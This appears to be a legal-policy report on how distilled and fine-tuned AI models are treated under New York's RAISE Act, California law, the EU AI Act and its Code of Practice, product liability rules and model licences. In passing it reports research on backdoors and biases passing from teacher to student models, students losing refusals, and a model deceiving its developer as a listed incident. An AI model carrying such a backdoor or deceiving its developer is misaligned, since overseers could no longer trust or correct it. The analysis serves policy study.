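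Whether to count the compute a teacher uses to write training data is a closer question. A broad reading of "trained using a quantity of computing power" could include it, since the student could not have trained on the data without it. A narrower reading would exclude it, because writing text is use of the teacher and not training of the student. The narrower reading is complicated by reinforcement learning, which the act expressly counts. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes on having the model write answers, so some text generation already counts. By analogy, the case for counting the teacher's compute is stronger when the teacher works inside an on-policy training run than when it generated a dataset months earlier.

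Generating training data usually takes little compute relative to the threshold. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active weight per token, so a teacher model with 500 billion active weights would use about $10^{24}$ operations to write a trillion tokens, which is 1 per cent of the threshold. Writing 30 trillion tokens, enough to pre-train a large model entirely on synthetic data, would take $3\times10^{25}$ operations, or 30 per cent. Counting data generation would therefore matter mainly for models already near the threshold and for those pre-trained largely on synthetic text.

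Law firms' guides from Cooley, Morrison Foerster (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), Davis Polk and Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) explain the threshold but don't mention a teacher's compute or the cost of generating data. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, so it could say how developers should count them. It may also consider further reporting requirements, which might include asking covered developers to name their teacher models.

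The table compares the two versions of the act on the assumption that each teacher qualified through its own compute and cost. The students in the first five rows are also assumed to have started from small base models and to have abilities similar to their teachers'.

| Student | Frontier model under the original text? | Frontier model under the amended text? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the teacher, trained on its text for 6 million dollars | Yes | No |
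| The same, for 4 million dollars | No | No |
| Student of a distilled student, for 6 million dollars | No | No |
| As large as the teacher, for 6 million dollars | No | No |
| Smaller, trained by reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades for 6 million dollars | Probably not | No |
| Trained with $1.2\times10^{26}$ operations for 150 million dollars | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of a frontier model, fine-tuned on another model's answers for 1 million dollars | Probably not | Yes |

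Under the amended rule, the compute used to train a frontier model counts towards a fine-tuned copy of it, but not towards a student that was built on a small base and trained on the frontier model's outputs. DeepSeek's Llama student of R1 is far below the threshold, and its weak refusals do not affect the count. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so pre-training its eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens took about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples would add well under a hundredth of the pre-training compute.

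Preferences hidden in number lists seem to pass only between models with a common base. If all traits passed this way, a rule that follows weights would make some sense. But in other experiments, a promotional bias and some backdoors passed between models from different companies, through ordinary answers or the teacher's probabilities. The compute rule follows weights, so it would not connect those students with their teachers.

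The act also leaves unclear who owes the duties for a fine-tuned copy. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it may have made a frontier model without using that much computing itself. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the act covers them. The European Union's test for this case is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

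### Weaker duties for the models that remain

The amendment also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The amendment removed the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk. It also lowered the maximum penalties to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, and Davis Polk notes that these penalties apply only to the larger developers.

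A distillation campaign is no longer reportable merely because it shows an increased risk. The list of critical safety incidents now covers theft or alteration of model weights that leads to injury, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk. Copying a model's abilities through its paid interface is not on the list, at least until the copy causes harm. Even then, the original model's developer has to report only incidents involving its own frontier models.

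Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, addresses incidents involving a frontier model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. According to the memo, the original developer's report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. This implies that Hochul expected the original developer to report some of these incidents. The amended act has no such sentence. It requires reports only about a developer's own frontier models and does not specify whether these include copies that someone else has modified.

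### California's earlier rules

California's legislature had tried a broader rule for derived models in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above 100 million dollars. It required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "covered model derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These derivatives were unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than $3\times10^{25}$ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations, at a cost above 10 million dollars, created a new covered model and took on the developer's duties for it.

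SB 1047 thus specified when responsibility for a modified copy moves from one person to another, which the amended RAISE Act leaves open. But every derivative on its list was a copy of the original model, so a student model with its own weights, trained on the original's answers, was not a derivative, however closely it imitated the original. Critics objected that a developer who published its weights could not control what strangers did with them. That objection would apply more strongly to student models, which can be trained on text that the developer never knew anyone had collected.

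Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Distillation is one of the main ways to make a small model more capable, so his objection was a good argument for a clause like New York's. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models based on the computing used to train them and has no distillation clause.

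A different California law, AB 2013, applies to student models of any size. Since 1 January 2026, developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data, with a few exceptions such as systems for national security. The summary must state whether they used synthetic data generation in development and give the sources or owners of the datasets, but the law does not expressly require developers to name the model that generated the synthetic data. A developer could therefore disclose that it used synthetic data without revealing whether the teacher was its own model or a competitor's.

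AB 2013 therefore requires disclosure from many developers whom SB 53 does not cover, but it does not require them to test a student model or train it to refuse. The disclosure could still help a company choosing a model by showing when to ask about the teacher. It would help more if developers had to name each teacher they knew of and say whether they had received text, probabilities or grades from it.

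### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all these state rules through pre-emption, by which valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard and directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department announced the task force on 9 January 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the RAISE Act and SB 53 stand unless Congress pre-empts them or a court strikes them down.

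Two proposals in Congress would do so, at least in part. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would pre-empt state laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The ban would very probably cover the compute rules in New York and California. It might also cover AB 2013, which regulates what developers disclose about training.

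Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, letting the federal government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws. A duty of care for whoever releases a model could cover student models without a distillation clause, because releasing an untested model might be careless whatever its origin or size. Whether it would do so depends on which companies and models the final text covers.

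Meanwhile, New York is preparing to enforce its act. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027.

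## European rules for modified and distilled models

New York removed distillation from its definition of a frontier model and kept a test based on compute. The EU's AI Act also relies largely on compute, but European Commission guidance lets developers of a student model leave out the compute that trained the teacher. Under the same guidance, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model on a teacher's answers will usually take on no new duties from the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

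### What providers have to do

The rules apply to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed and places it on the EU market under their own name. This includes providers based outside the EU and those who give their models away. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training exceeded that threshold, while a model below the threshold can be if its abilities are unusually broad.

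According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. None of these general duties requires a provider to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

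The main safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York and California. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the Act's threshold. It must also test the model (including with adversarial prompts), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to the model's safeguards.

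A model can also be classified as having systemic risk without passing the compute threshold. It qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. This could cover a student that caught up with the frontier with little compute, without anyone having to identify its teacher. A student slightly behind the frontier would be harder to classify this way, even if it were dangerous.

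### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, which include DeepSeek's R1 and its original distilled models.

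The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests also covered cybersecurity and copyright, and that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies. The AI Office expects to use its formal powers mainly when discussions with a company fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

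The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes no changes to the compute thresholds or the treatment of modified models. The changes it does describe include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the threshold it describes matches the Commission's text of 18 July 2025, so the dates may be mistakes.

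### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else modifies it, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission's guidelines try to fill this gap. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of this is

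$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where each $C$ is an amount of training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text.

A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The table shows the effect, using Llama-3.1-8B as the smaller model and a hypothetical larger one.

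| Original model | Original compute known? | Modifier becomes provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations | Yes | $2.4\times10^{23}$ |
| The same | No | $3.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Model with systemic risk, $5\times10^{25}$ operations | Yes | $1.7\times10^{25}$ |
| The same | No | $3.3\times10^{24}$ |

For any model above the relevant threshold, the substitute figure is stricter than the real one would be. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore makes its customers more likely to become providers, although many customers could roughly estimate that compute from the model's size and the amount of training data.

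A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the safety duties for the modified model. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

The rule does not apply to a provider that changes its own model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, the provider's later training never creates a new model. That training is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the original duties continue.

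Compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the firm has seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines leave room for such cases because they treat the one-third figure only as an indication of a significant change. In its answers to common questions, however, the European Commission describes reaching that figure as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, and calls it a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

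DeepSeek fine-tuned its Llama student on 800,000 samples from R1. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek made two passes through them, this took about $4\times10^{20}$ operations, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount that would make DeepSeek the student's provider. The training turned a base model into a reasoning model that answered about half of the harmful requests in one set of tests. Meta remains the provider of its own Llama model, but its duties do not cover the changes DeepSeek made. Even if DeepSeek did count as the student's provider, it would mainly have to provide documentation, and the open-source exemption could remove much of that requirement.

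The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) would have required a company that modifies a model without systemic risk, and pushes its total compute above $10^{25}$ operations, to assess the risk, since nobody had done so before. The final guidelines omit this rule, which leaves a gap. If a model took $9\times10^{24}$ operations and another company adds $2\times10^{24}$, the total is $1.1\times10^{25}$, but the addition is only 22 per cent of the original, so the company does not become the provider under the one-third rule. The gap affects original models between $7.5\times10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission could still close it case by case by finding that the modification significantly changed the systemic risk.

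A series of smaller changes can have a similar effect. If three companies in succession each add 30 per cent to the compute of the model they receive, the total more than doubles, though no company adds more than a third. The guidelines have no rule for adding up changes made by unconnected companies.

### Whether distillation modifies the teacher

Distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so in ordinary language the developer has modified the student's base model and only used the teacher. The guidelines fit this reading, since they describe modification as typically meaning further training on additional data and suggest that control of the model's weights may help to show who modified it. A company that collects answers through a paid interface neither controls the teacher's weights nor trains the teacher.

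The strongest argument for treating Alibaba as a modifier of Claude is still weak. It relies on a passage in the Commission's guidelines that lists distillation, along with compressing and merging weights, as a technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. That passage is about a provider developing its own models, and the Commission says that different considerations apply when someone else modifies a model.

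Treating the teacher as the modified model could also weaken the rule. Suppose training the teacher took $6\times10^{24}$ operations, training the student's base model took $6\times10^{23}$, and a developer uses $3\times10^{23}$ for distillation. That is half the base model's compute, which is above the one-third threshold, so the developer becomes the student's provider. But the same distillation uses only a twentieth of the teacher's compute, which is well below the threshold.

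The base model determines which test applies. A developer that trains a student model from random weights, or from its own base model, is the provider if the student is general-purpose. A developer that starts from another company's model has to apply the one-third rule to that model. Neither test depends on which traits the student acquired from the teacher.

The rules are less clear when a company distils its own teacher model. If the passage about distillation is read broadly, the student is part of the teacher's lifecycle, so the duties for a teacher with systemic risk also cover a small student. But under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, so a student with its own pre-training run would be a separate model. The Commission could usefully settle this, because companies so commonly distil their own models.

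### Counting the teacher's compute

To decide whether a student has passed $10^{25}$ operations, its developer has to add up

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{starting weights}} + C_{\text{further training}} + C_{\text{non-public synthetic data}}$$

The first term is the compute used to train any existing weights the student starts from. The last term is the compute used to run a teacher when the resulting data are not publicly accessible. This includes the compute for discarded answers, so a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

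Under the guidelines, developers may leave out several things, including "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". The table shows how the rules apply to a student model.

| Compute used for | Counts towards $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the student's base model | Yes |
| Training the student on the teacher's answers | Yes |
| Running the teacher to write non-public data | Yes |
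| Running the teacher to write publicly accessible data | No |
| Running the teacher to score the student's own text | Probably |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's outputs. The guidelines do not mention this scoring, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the exemption covers only the teacher's training. A developer would therefore struggle to justify excluding the compute used for scoring.

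The count for the $10^{23}$ threshold is narrower. It includes only compute that contributes directly to updates of the model's weights, so it excludes the compute a teacher uses to write a dataset in advance. It is less clear whether the count includes the compute a teacher uses for scoring during on-policy distillation, since each update uses the teacher's probabilities directly.

The source of the training data can determine whether a student is presumed to have systemic risk. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses $8\times10^{24}$ operations to train a student from scratch. A teacher with 500 billion active weights generates three trillion tokens, and the developer keeps one trillion for training. At about two operations per active weight per token, generating the data takes $3\times10^{24}$ operations. This brings the total to $1.1\times10^{25}$, so the student is presumed to have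 systemic risk. If the developer had downloaded the same trillion tokens from a public dataset, the student would have been identical, but the total would have stayed at $8\times10^{24}$.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. That is a good reason for text found in a web crawl, but not for a dataset the developer generated. Read literally, the exemption could let a developer reduce its total by publishing its own synthetic data.

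Copying a model through a paid interface adds little to the compute count. Anthropic attributes about 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and the teacher had 500 billion active weights, generating the answers would have taken about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold. Alibaba would have to estimate the actual figure because it does not know Claude's size, and the guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error.

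DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently, saying that the compute count for a distilled or quantised model must take into account the compute used to create the original. This is right for quantisation, because the quantised model contains the original weights, stored with less precision. For distillation, it conflicts with the exemption for the teacher's training compute. Training a student with one billion weights from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes about $6\times10^{22}$ operations, which is below the general-purpose threshold under the Commission's text. DLA Piper's reading would put the student above the threshold by adding the teacher's compute.

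DLA Piper's conclusion could still be right for some students. If a developer makes the student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest, the student starts from the teacher's weights, and the compute used to train those weights counts. A student that a company makes from its own teacher might also belong to the teacher's lifecycle. But the Commission added the exemption after the April 2025 consultation draft, which didn't include it, so it seems to have made a deliberate choice for distillation in general.

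### When one model's safety assessment can support another

In the EU, the results of a safety assessment, as well as duties, can carry over from one model to another. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet the Act's safety duties. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it normally has to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. The company can do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which it has to judge separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

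The reference model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025 or have been through a full assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

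- The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher.

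The company must justify its reliance on the reference model in its report to the AI Office. It then does not have to give outside evaluators the free access that the Code otherwise requires after release. It also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra work to do on them.

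A company that distils its own model could use this route, since the Code assumes that it knows its own models well enough. Any other company would need all the information needed for a full assessment of the teacher model, including the weights, so one that collected answers through a competitor's paid interface would not qualify. A company that downloaded an open-weight teacher would have the weights but perhaps not the rest of the information.

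Most students can easily meet the benchmark condition because they are usually less capable than their teachers. Meeting it is little evidence that a student kept the teacher's refusals. The last condition does cover tendencies and safeguards, but it depends partly on what the company knows, and a company that has not tested the student may not know that it differs from the teacher. Published results should make that ignorance hard to excuse. R1's students answered many harmful requests, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments a student did better on an ordinary safety test while acquiring a backdoor. A company that relies on the teacher's assessment should at least test the student's refusals directly, with and without any trigger it has reason to suspect.

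If a reference model loses its status, a company that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similarly safe probably cannot serve as a reference itself, because a reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A company with a long chain of student models would then have to compare each one with a fully assessed model, which prevents small increases in risk from building up unnoticed from one student to the next.

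The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used the term "safely derived" for models that could benefit from an earlier assessment, which implied that they descended from the assessed model. The final conditions require a comparison but not descent, so a student can qualify by comparison with a model that is not its teacher. This is an improvement, since being trained on a safe model's outputs is weak evidence that a student is safe. However, the final test is only as reliable as the comparison, which the Code allows the company to make itself.

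### Naming the teacher in the training-data summary

Every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must publish a summary of the model's training content. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* dates the Commission's template for these summaries to 24 July 2025. The template requires providers to state whether they, or someone acting for them, used AI to create synthetic data to train the model. If so, they must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and describe any other models they used, including their own unreleased ones.

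The EU requirement goes further than California's AB 2013, which lets developers leave the teacher model unnamed. If Anthropic's allegations about Alibaba are correct, the EU summaries for the Qwen models concerned should name Claude. By naming it, Alibaba would publicly admit to what Anthropic calls a breach of its terms. A company in that position has a strong reason to leave the teacher out, but an incomplete summary could lead to a fine.

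The summary is less informative when the provider did not commission the data. A public dataset of chatbot answers belongs in the section on public datasets, and a page copied from the web belongs in the section on web scraping, where providers list the domains they took the most content from. Neither entry necessarily identifies the model that wrote the text. A reader might be able to trace training data back through several summaries, but only until they reach a model that was never on the EU market or text whose origin nobody recorded.

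A downstream modifier who stays below the one-third threshold does not have to publish a summary. DeepSeek's Llama student would be exempt if DeepSeek released it today, even though its developer knows which teacher it used. Lawmakers could require such modifiers to name a known teacher without imposing any of a provider's other duties. This would take little effort, and users would know which traits to test for.

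### Liability for defective models

The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects the software causes in that product.

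A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Product-safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

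This test has no compute threshold. A company could fine-tune a chat model with a thousandth of the compute used to train it, weaken its refusals and become liable as a manufacturer, while owing none of a provider's duties under the AI Act. The modifier has a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This can be hard to show in a neural network, because fine-tuning may change every weight. The best evidence would be experimental results showing that the original model already had the defect.

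Further training of a released model can be a substantial modification, and whoever carries it out and supplies the result takes on the liability. Training data alone cannot be one, because it has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. Distillation does not modify the teacher model, but the student model's developer can still be liable as its manufacturer.

An injured person may also have a claim against the teacher's developer, but only if the teacher supplied a component. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service integrated into or connected to a product. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The weights of a base model fit this definition well because they become part of the student, but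 a separate teacher's weights do not.

It is harder to say whether the teacher's answers count as a component. They are intangible, and people often call training data the raw material of AI. But the directive's recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product", and training usually leaves no identifiable copy of a particular answer in the finished model. A court could reasonably decide either way. The case for calling data a component seems strongest for a dataset sold specifically for training, and weakest for answers that a competitor collected without permission. If the answers were collected that way, the teacher's developer could also argue that it never placed a training dataset on the market.

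Even if a court accepted that data can be a component, the injured person would have to show that the data were defective and caused the student's defect. To make this easier, the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The data's seller could reply that the student's design caused the defect. That dispute could be difficult to resolve, because in the number-list experiments the same lists gave one model a strong preference for cats and left models built on other bases almost unchanged.

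## Licences that follow a model's outputs

US and EU laws place few duties on someone who trains a student model on another company's outputs, but some private licences explicitly impose such duties. Under the OpenRAIL licences (Open Responsible AI Licenses), for example, a developer who trains a student to imitate a licensed teacher must forbid the student's users from using it to spread harmful falsehoods. These duties cover how people use the student, but do not require anyone to test it or train it to refuse harmful requests.

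### Restrictions that pass to the student

BigScience (2022), a collaborative research project, wrote the Open RAIL-M licence for general use. Its definition of a derivative includes any model made by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" of the original, and expressly mentions training on synthetic data. Anyone who publishes such a model, or offers it as an online service, must include the licence's use restrictions in their own terms and give recipients a copy of the licence. The 13 restrictions include bans on giving medical advice, impersonating people without their consent, and predicting who will commit crimes.

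This definition is wider than the distillation clause that New York repealed. It has no cost threshold, does not require the teacher to be larger than the student and is not limited to supervised learning, so it covers on-policy distillation and probably training on a teacher's grades. Its main limit is that the transfer must happen "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". A developer who trains a spam filter on the teacher's answers, or whose web crawl happens to include some of them, has probably not made a derivative.

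BigScience used the same definition in its earlier licence for the language model BLOOM, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, and BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* repeats it for models that write code. The clause can conflict with other licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the GPL, a common open-source licence, forbids extra restrictions on derived works. A developer who fine-tuned GPL-licensed weights on an OpenRAIL teacher's answers might be unable to publish the student without breaking one of the two licences.

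### How Google, Meta and DeepSeek changed their terms

Google adopted nearly the same definition for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* require anyone who distributes a student model trained to imitate Gemma to pass on Google's list of prohibited uses. They also define "Output" to include text generated by a derivative of Gemma, which gives Google an argument that the restrictions also cover a model trained on the student's outputs.

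Since April 2026 these terms have applied only to models older than Gemma 4. Google's 2 April announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), put the new models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that neither restricts uses nor mentions model outputs. A model trained to imitate Gemma 3 therefore comes with use restrictions, while one trained to imitate Gemma 4 does not. Google kept the old definition for its medical models, according to a July 2026 copy of the *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*.

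According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbid using the models' outputs to train other models. From Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allows it, but anyone who distributes a model trained this way must, in the words of the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, "include 'Llama' at the beginning of any such AI model name". On Meta's account, a product that contains Llama itself must also come with a copy of the licence, but a model trained only on Llama's outputs need not.

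The name discloses more to users about the student's origin than California's training-data law requires. But the naming rule covers outputs of Meta's own models, so it probably doesn't apply to a third model trained on the student's text.

Meta has since dropped the rule for its newest open model, Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the new licence a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. Muse Glimmer was itself distilled from another Meta model, Muse Spark. In the model's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails, but the licence does not require them.

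Meta also relied partly on an earlier model's safety assessment. It tested Muse Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology directly, but inferred that the model's cyber and loss-of-control risks were moderate or lower because the model is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0. This inference is reasonable for risks that depend on capability, but not for refusals, which Meta tested separately.

DeepSeek went furthest in loosening its terms. In January 2025 it released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and announced that "API outputs can now be used for fine-tuning & distillation". It explained that non-standard licences can burden developers, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. Anyone who distils R1 under these terms takes on no duty to DeepSeek about how people use the student model.

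The student may still be subject to its base model's licence. For example, DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's outputs, and Meta's licence applies to the resulting weights. Read literally, that licence required the model's name to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Teacher's terms | May a user train a general-purpose student on the outputs? | What must go with a student trained only on outputs |
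|---|---|---|
| BigScience Open RAIL-M | Yes | 13 use restrictions and a copy of the licence |
| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Yes | Google's use restrictions and a copy of the terms |
| Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | Yes | Nothing |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | No | – |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Yes | A name beginning with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT) | Yes | Nothing |

### Terms that forbid competing models

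Companies that sell access to closed models usually restrict copying instead. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version current in late November 2026, forbid customers to access Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's approval. A June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers, with some exceptions, to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* has a similar rule, so Google restricted training on its closed models' outputs while allowing it for its open models.

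OpenAI's clause covers what a customer later does with the text, while Anthropic's covers the purpose for which the customer used Claude. A customer who collected answers for a help desk and decided a year later to train a chatbot on them has clearly broken a rule like OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's, the customer could argue that their purpose was permitted when they collected the answers. The customer might also close the account before training the chatbot, because Anthropic does not list this clause among those that survive termination. Anthropic could reply that the ban must survive to serve its purpose, a ground for survival that the terms also allow.

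Anthropic justifies the ban partly on safety grounds. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* repeats the warning about lost safeguards and adds that the company cannot monitor how people use the students. Yet the ban depends only on whether the student competes with Claude. Like H.R. 8283, it applies regardless of whether the student is safe. Anthropic lets customers train summarisation tools and classifiers on Claude's outputs, and the clause doesn't require them to add safeguards.

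The help page is also inconsistent, because it permits summarisation tools but prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is the usual way to train a summarisation tool on another model's summaries. A cautious customer would ask for written permission.

### Who has agreed to the terms

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic's terms take effect when a customer accepts them or first uses the service, and they make the customer responsible for everything done through the account. They also forbid helping someone else train a competing model, so a reseller who collects answers for a laboratory to use that way breaks them. If only the reseller has an account, the laboratory may not have broken any contract with Anthropic, but it could face a claim for inducing the reseller's breach if it knew about the terms.

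Open-weight licences have a similar gap. Suppose a researcher generates a million answers with Gemma 3. If she uses them to train a general-purpose student model to imitate Gemma and publishes that model, her licence must include Google's restrictions, which then apply to anyone who downloads it. But she can publish the answers as a dataset without the restrictions, because Google's terms state that "Outputs are not deemed Model Derivatives".

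A start-up that downloads the dataset and trains its own imitation of Gemma has made what Google defines as a derivative. Google's terms treat using a derivative as acceptance, but the start-up may never have seen them. A court would probably not enforce the terms against someone who had no notice of them, so the restrictions would probably not extend past the dataset. Under BigScience's licence, the researcher remains accountable for later uses of the text she generated, so the teacher model's owner might have a claim against her over the start-up's conduct, though it would be hard to prove what became of her text.

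An American case from 1996, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, dealt with a comparable problem. A company sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that forbade commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online for a fee. The court enforced the licence against the buyer even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. It added that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy in the street. The same reasoning would protect a stranger who finds Claude's answers on a forum.

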